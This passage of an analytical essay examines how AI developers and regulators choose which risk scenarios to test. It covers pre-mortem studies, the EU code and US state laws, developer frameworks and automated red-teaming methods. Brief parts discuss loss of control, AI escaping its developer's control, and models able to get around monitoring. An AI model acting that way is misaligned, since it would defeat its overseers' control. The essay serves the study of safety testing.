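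*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who considered how to respond to a warning about a security breach at their university. Imagining failure reduced their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the pre-mortem alone and those who did it in groups, though an experiment this small could reliably detect only a large difference.

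*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of pre-mortem experiments, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly were less confident than those who imagined doing well, but they were also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

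A developer with the same habit would fill its list with ingenious criminals and reckless competitors and leave out its own untested filter. That could easily bias the choice of scenarios toward attacks and away from mistakes the developer could fix itself. But the participants were individuals judging their own performance, and much of sport really is luck, so the effect may be weaker in a team reviewing a shared plan. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes a study of 187 undergraduates in which teams that held a pre-mortem did take steps to improve their results.

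### Finding failures that really happen

To test whether pre-mortems help people predict failures, researchers need to compare the failures people list with what actually went wrong. An experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016 comes closest. As Collins describes it, 101 experienced program managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to upgrade a torpedo, which exploded on contact, with a fuse that would set it off near its target. Each team had 45 minutes to list risks and suggest changes, using either brainstorming or a pre-mortem.

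The scenario came from a real project whose managers had missed some unlikely but very damaging problems. Teams that used a pre-mortem were better at naming those problems. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used also rated more of the pre-mortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible.

This is the best evidence for the method, but it covers one historical case and only about twenty teams. Counting hits also favors longer lists. If each reason has an independent 5% chance of matching a real failure, a list of ten includes at least one match 40% of the time and a list of thirteen 49% of the time, even if the team's judgment is no better. The longer list is still useful if the team can check every item with little effort. But a red team with time to test only three of the thirteen also needs to know which three to pick.

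In an earlier experiment that Dickinson reviews, 111 auditors from a large accounting firm looked for ways a client might be committing fraud. A pre-mortem produced more and better ideas than brainstorming. A field experiment with 52 army cadets measured performance instead of ideas. Teams completed six timed exercises, half after a pre-mortem and half after ordinary military planning. After a pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer. However, a pre-mortem might make people more careful in general without helping them foresee any particular problem.

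Dickinson found only a handful of experiments on the method in 2018, when a Google search for it returned 278,000 results.

### Permission to doubt and the effect of imagined stories

Some of the reasons people give in pre-mortems are mundane. In another of Klein's examples, a senior executive explained that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned the deadline in a 90-minute meeting. Participants write their reasons on a blank sheet of paper, which, unlike the diagram in the fault-tree experiments, doesn't suggest that the list of causes is already complete. Faily, Parkin and Lyle used pre-mortems to assess cybersecurity risks in 2014 and found that people with no technical background could readily take part.

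But the exercise also asks people to imagine an outcome, which can make it seem more likely, as it did in the experiment on the 1976 election. Treating the failure as certain encourages people to describe particular incidents, which are easy to turn into a convincing story. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) also argues that people picture future events as typical examples of their kind, while memories of past events are more varied because they draw on what really happened. The failure in a pre-mortem is imaginary, even if the leader says it has already happened, so ten people asked how an AI model caused a disaster may all write down the same engineered virus.

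If a pre-mortem makes failure seem more likely overall, that may do no harm when a team is deciding whether to release a model, since it can offset the optimism of people who have worked on the model for a year. It is more of a problem when a team is ranking threats, because only the threats that someone imagined will seem more likely.

Pre-mortems are better suited to adding scenarios to a list than to ranking them, though some versions do both. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have participants assess which failures are at all likely. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course taught by Klein, includes a technique for prioritizing failures. If the people who have just invented the stories also judge how likely they are, their estimates may reflect how well the group received the stories.

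A team could instead pass the list to people who weren't there, with each failure cut to one plain sentence and mixed with threats that nobody mentioned. Collecting the handwritten sheets would also help, because under Klein's procedure the group records each reason once, and the final list doesn't show whether one person or seven wrote it. If seven people name the same failure, that may be a serious warning, or they may all have read the same article.

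Asking each person for several different failures should help too. Explaining how one outcome could happen makes it seem more likely, and psychologists have found that also explaining a plausible alternative reduces this effect. But the experiment on assertiveness suggests asking each person for far fewer than twelve failures.

### Giving people different parts of the scenario space

Another remedy is to assign each participant a different part of the scenario space, using a table of actors, methods and targets like those in morphological analysis. Suppose the table has 40 kinds of failure, and eight people each write about five. If they choose at random, the group will cover about 26 of the 40 on average:

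40 × (1 − (35 ÷ 40)⁸) ≈ 26

If the leader of a pre-mortem gives each person five kinds of disaster that nobody else has, the group covers all 40 kinds. It would cover far fewer if everyone thought of the same few disasters.

Assigning parts of the table can keep people from raising their own worries. The quiet team member who knew about the laptops might never have mentioned them if the leader had told him to explain an attack by foreign spies. Some people will also get a part of the table they know nothing about and fill the page with guesses. A team could avoid much of this by starting with an open round, in which everyone writes whatever worries them, and handing out assignments only in a second round. The leader could also ask one participant to explain a failure that doesn't fit anywhere in the table.

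*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) suggests dimensions for such a table, including the people affected, the ways they use the system, its outputs, and the types of harm. It also warns that checklists tend to be too general and often hide their writers' norms. The assignments could have the same problems, since someone has to draw up the table. No published experiment seems to have compared assigned pre-mortems with open ones.

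A team can also run a pre-mortem on its own choice of scenarios. The leader announces that a serious incident has occurred and that it wasn't among the 20 scenarios the team tested. Participants then explain why the team left it out. They might write that nobody on the team had ever worked in a hospital, or that the test needed a specialist the company didn't want to pay for. The team can act on either answer before it knows what the incident will be.

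### Pre-mortems on AI

No AI developer or government agency seems to have published the results of a pre-mortem on an AI system, though some publications recommend the method. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), for example, proposes that US defense and intelligence agencies use pre-mortems to plan for worst cases, much as they already use war games.

The closest official experience with pre-mortems comes from military planning. In an article for the Atlantic Council, Miller and Rosenblum describe how a red team led by Miller from 2002 to 2007 reviewed a couple of dozen concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. They report that every pre-mortem taught the team and the plan's sponsors something new. They don't compare pre-mortems with ordinary criticism, though, and two hours of that might also have taught them something new.

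Writers on AI safety sometimes use "pre-mortem" to mean a thought experiment. One online proposal is based on the premise that safety research has made a catastrophe more likely, for instance because a partial fix led companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have withheld. The proposal includes a hypothesis and a plan for confidential interviews, but no list of failures from a team that had tried the exercise.

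*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with specialists, used the opposite framing. It asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented an existential catastrophe from AI, and to explain how. This is a reasonable way to find promising research, but people explaining a success have little reason to mention a threat that everyone overlooked.

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested other structured exercises in ten workshops, where 54 people worked out the possible effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys. They screened 30 methods and kept six as suitable, but the pre-mortem was not among the six. Help from an AI tool improved the assessments of the chatbot but not those of the kidney system, where expertise mattered more. A similar workshop could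 compare a pre-mortem with free brainstorming.

A chatbot can write a pre-mortem in seconds, but it may name the wrong uncertainties. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which factual questions a set of AI-generated forecasts would disagree on. Some forecasts were about basketball games, and others were about events such as an airline's possible bankruptcy. The researchers used 11 prompts for the non-basketball events, including a pre-mortem. The predicted questions overlapped with the actual disagreements less than when the researchers randomly shuffled questions between the lists.

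That doesn't mean the predictions were worse than guesses, because a shuffle shows how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same source. For events like the bankruptcy, the predicting model saw only the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. Reber and colleagues compared the predictions with disagreements between forecasts, not with the causes of real failures. Their results are a reason to give a chatbot the full release plan and test results before asking it why the release failed, and to have staff write their own lists before they see its answer.

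## How AI developers and regulators choose which scenarios to test

The leading AI developers start by picking a few broad categories of risk, such as cyberattacks. They then write threat models for each and test whether a new model could make those threats real. Testers may never examine a danger that fits none of the categories. Laws and codes in Europe and the United States now partly determine which risks developers test.

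### Europe's four compulsory risks

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the European Union's voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models. Before a major step such as releasing a new model, a developer identifies the large-scale risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and adds safeguards. The developer repeats this process until every risk is acceptable, as CSET explains.

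Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over an AI system
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must also look for other risks. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, the developer compiles a list of candidates from outside information and tests of its own model. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the candidates fall into broad categories: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society's well-being.

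The developer then considers where each risk comes from, such as what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to. It also considers the nature of the risk, which according to Chin includes whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact, develops quickly, sets off further harms or is hard to reverse.

These grounds leave a lot of room for judgment. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, could count as a risk to public health, and it affects many people. But it develops slowly, and a model doesn't need the most advanced capabilities to cause it, so two developers could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about whether to test for it.

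The search for further risks seems to have had little effect so far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with the European code and Californian law, covers only the four compulsory risks. The compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 covers the same four, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*. The companies may have looked hard and found nothing else that qualified, but they also have a reason not to add a fifth risk, because it would mean more work and another commitment to keep.

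Besides scenarios for each risk, the code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior, which could reveal a danger nobody had listed. It also calls for "state of the art" methods for modelling how a risk could lead to harm, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are.

### What California and New York count as catastrophic

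California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, while leaving them flexibility in how they do it, as Anthropic explains. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

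- given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 defined the harm it covers as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought this definition close to California's.

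The definition's "single incident" requirement excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. If criminals use a model for 100,000 voice-cloning frauds that cost $20,000 each, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. The requirement also excludes a gradual concentration of economic power. The condition about oversight may exclude a cyberattack that a criminal group directs at every step, even if a model wrote all the malware.

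A narrow legal definition is easier to enforce, and a legislature can deal with fraud or monopoly in other laws. But it becomes a problem if developers treat it as a complete list of what to test.

### The developers' own criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most explicit criteria. The company tracks a category closely, with tests for every major release, only if the risk meets all five:

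- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow how close a model is to making the harm possible.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost and with that kind of attacker.
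- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent or repair it.

Under OpenAI's fourth criterion, an old kind of attack counts as new if AI makes it feasible for amateurs. This avoids the mistake of ruling out amateurs because of their past record.

Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria, however, makes it easy to miss a serious one. If each criterion wrongly rejects one serious risk in ten, and the errors are independent, only 59% of serious risks pass all five (0.9⁵). OpenAI partly makes up for this with "research categories", which don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop threat models and tests for them.

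The measurability criterion makes sense for a testing program, because a test without a clear result has no value. But it favors dangers that are easy to turn into test questions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar compromise. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now the company evaluates only the automation of AI research, partly because that is easier to assess.

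Anthropic's policy requires the company to state its selection criteria in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months, but doesn't list any itself. The policy defines "catastrophic" harms as the most severe ones, such as threats to humanity's existence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the capabilities the model would need. Its thresholds for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks are qualitative, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

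| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity required | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Severe harm, with no figure |
| Main categories | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |

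An attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic under Californian law but fall below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI therefore now uses one definition of severe harm for its own policy and another for its legal obligations. Its framework for legal compliance mentions "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas the law also counts serious injuries.

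### Categories added, dropped and downgraded

Developers have changed these lists several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for helping state CBRN programs | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It doesn't meet the definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological weapons to research | Building them is very hard, and much of the information is classified |
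| April 2025 | OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement separately and moves other kinds of autonomy to research | The threat models for the others are not mature enough |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | To build on its research into how AI manipulates people |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its policy, and its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons | None in the policy's change log |
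| May 2026 | OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its legal framework | To meet legal requirements |

Persuasion attracted the most attention. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse.

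OpenAI reasonably argued that testing before release is a poor way to deal with manipulation. A propaganda campaign depends on fake accounts, timing and an audience, none of which a tester can see in a model's answers. But OpenAI's severity criterion covers only deaths, injuries and economic damage. Saeri and colleagues later surveyed specialists using a scale that also covered harm to democracy, and the specialists put false information among the five most severe risks. OpenAI and the specialists may have expected the same effects from manipulation but disagreed about which ones count as harm.

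OpenAI put manipulation back in its documents thirteen months later, but in a weaker form. The legal framework defines three levels of danger each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes the company's approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better. A law or code can make a developer list a risk without making it study that risk in the same depth as others.

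OpenAI gave nuclear weapons lower priority, although few threats are more vivid. It considers nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones, but says that material and equipment are difficult to obtain and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The difficulty of obtaining material and equipment makes an attack less likely. The need for a classified setting is a reason to hand the testing to a government rather than do less of it.

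Anthropic has used different lists of threats for different purposes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its August 2026 risk report describes three threat models, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. But its legal compliance framework covers cyberattacks, and in June 2026 Anthropic named offensive cyber operations as one of four risks that regulation should prioritize.

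A high severity bar could explain the difference, since a cyberattack might ruin a hospital system without threatening civilization. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands that argument but finds the omission odd, and thinks the company needs to deal with cyber risks in practice.

### A change of priorities after an incident

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

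This does not look like a recency effect, because the test results would have been evidence about a more capable model even if the incident had not happened. The framework had also warned in April 2025, before the danger was in the news, that a model able to get around monitoring or isolation could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

The weakness was that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, such as training its most advanced models by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for successful actions), and hadn't covered every run in which a model could use tools. It then extended monitoring to all such training and testing runs for models above a certain capability. This adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it monitors. OpenAI also said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

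By late September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes moving toward safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The writers of a safety case have to argue that nothing important can go wrong, which may reveal more gaps than a list of tests would. But they still have to think of what could go wrong.

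### How red teams get their topics and testers

A developer then uses its categories to recruit testers. For the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a document describing the model's abilities, risks and tests, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its way of finding experts probably favored risks already prominent among academics and AI companies.

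Letting testers choose their own topics doesn't solve the problem of vivid scenarios crowding out the rest. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, describes 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers, made by paid members of the public who chose their own topics. People who choose freely are likely to try whatever comes to mind, so the availability heuristic could affect which harms they test. Experts with an assigned topic may know more about it, but whoever assigned it has already decided what matters.

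OpenAI's current framework tests models in two stages. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, which measure dangerous capabilities indirectly. The company's Safety Advisory Group can end testing there if the results are low, or ask for a "deep dive" if they are high or unclear, which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. This saves scarce specialists for the models that need them, but if the automated tests miss a danger, the specialists may never look for it. The Future of Life Institute also says that OpenAI's thresholds have no clear link to particular tests.

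OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one category. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, arguing that biological threats could be more severe. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore look safer than it is.

System cards are a poor guide to how developers divide their effort among threat categories. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the evaluations in each tracked category, and Anthropic promises to publish its threat models, evidence and safeguards. Neither promises to say how much staff time or money each category received. Counting the tests in each category doesn't reveal much about effort, because an automated quiz might take an hour while a laboratory study might take several months.

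Developers also choose outsiders to check their work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. The four groups will assess how well OpenAI aligns, safeguards and monitors its models. Someone interested in fraud or the labor market would probably have chosen different groups.

Outside review can find serious problems within a threat category. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to judge the information, reasoning and conclusions in a risk report. It doesn't specifically ask them whether it left out an important threat, though they are free to say so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the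 AI policy research center GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still depend largely on the company's self-reporting.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that organizations differ widely in why they red-team, what they test, under what conditions, and what they do with the results, so two companies can both say they red-teamed a model for cyber risks even if their tests had almost nothing in common.

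### Automated searches for different failures

Developers can have one AI model write test requests for another and a third judge the answers. This lets them try far more requests than human testers could. But a model rewarded only for finding failures tends to find one and repeat it. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained a model this way, and more than three quarters of the questions from one version contained the same word.

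One remedy is to reward the program for variety as well as success. The program represents each request as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and it gets extra credit for requests far from those it has already tried. The average distance between requests then serves as a measure of diversity, but it can be misleading because two requests with very different wording may reveal the same weakness.

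Another remedy is to divide the search into the cells of a grid. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid whose dimensions include the kind of harm. Its program keeps the most effective request found for each cell, then alters existing requests to fill other cells or replace weaker entries. Coverage is the share of cells in which the program has found a failure.

Suppose a grid crosses ten kinds of harm with ten languages, making 100 cells. A program that finds 5,000 failures in three cells covers 3% of the grid, while one that finds a single failure in each of 60 cells covers 60%. The second program gives the developer a much better idea of where the model is weak. Empty cells are harder to interpret, since the model may be safe there or the program may not have searched well.

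As with morphological analysis, a grid with no dimension for long conversations can be filled without the program ever trying one. The model that judges the answers may also detect dangerous answers about famous threats more reliably than those about obscure threats, which would make the obscure threats look safer.

A team can estimate how many kinds of failure it has missed by running two independent searches. If one finds 40 kinds, the other finds 30, and 20 appear in both, a standard estimate of the total is

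40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two searches together found 50 kinds, so about ten remain to be found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that every kind of failure is equally easy to find. If both searches look in the same places, they will share more findings and the estimate will be too low.

### Why developers concentrate on a few severe risks

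Good tests take a lot of work. A developer may need secure facilities, laboratory experiments and specialists to find out whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. SaferAI found that such experts are scarce, and a company that divided its few specialists among 24 risks might learn almost nothing about any of them.

Testing too often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic originally evaluated its models at least every three months, but extended this to six months in 2024 because teams were spending their time on frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Adding more categories to test could also leave teams less time to test each one thoroughly.

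Shared categories also make it easier to compare companies. Chin notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior as areas of consensus. However, the comparison depends on how each company defines its thresholds. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with known weapons compared with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, gives a world with the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. The two companies could test equally capable models and report different amounts of added risk.

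The main drawback of agreement is that developers may all miss the same risk. Suppose three developers each have a 30% chance of overlooking a serious risk. If they choose their categories independently, all three overlook it 2.7% of the time. If they copy one list, that rises to 30%. Real companies are somewhere in between. OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria and followed Anthropic's example in some of its reports. Copying a good idea is sensible, but it makes the similarity of the lists weaker evidence that they cover every serious risk.

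Slow harms are the most clearly neglected. OpenAI's fifth criterion and the single-incident rule in California law both favor sudden disasters. Competitive dynamics and power centralization ranked among the five most severe risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, yet neither is a main category in any of the three developers' frameworks. Regulators or outside researchers are probably better placed than red teams to examine these risks, especially since a developer has an obvious conflict of interest in judging whether it has become too powerful.

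Sorting risks into categories can also make combinations of them easy to miss. Chin observes that people often neglect second-order effects, such as political instability after mass unemployment. The frameworks do include some combinations of risks already on their lists. OpenAI considers what a model with strong cyber skills could do if it also worked for long periods without supervision, and Anthropic considers that automated AI research could make the other threats on its list arrive sooner.

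None of this proves that vividness determined the categories. Weapons and cyberattacks are dramatic, but the specialists in that survey also rated them among the most severe risks. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, even though it is abstract. The written criteria explain the lists fairly well, though people may have written them to fit the threats they already had in mind.

### Testing scenarios that rank low

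Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework reserves a share of testing for randomly chosen or low-ranked scenarios, and the European code doesn't require it. OpenAI gives some attention to risks outside its main list through its research categories, but it picks those risks deliberately. In open-ended testing, testers follow whatever they notice. Anthropic also uses bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, but these outsiders look where they expect to succeed.

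A developer could do part of the random check suggested for morphological analysis with each model release. Suppose 10% of the scenarios it ranked too low to test are serious. If it tests three of these scenarios at random on each of the eight models it releases in a year, it has a 92% chance of picking at least one serious scenario (1 − 0.9²⁴). If only 1% are serious, the chance is about 21%, and the developer would learn less from finding none.

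Most of these tests would produce dull results, and a manager facing a release deadline might cut them first. Some would need specialists the company doesn't have. The company could draw only from scenarios its current testers can handle, but that would leave out the ones nobody on the staff understands.
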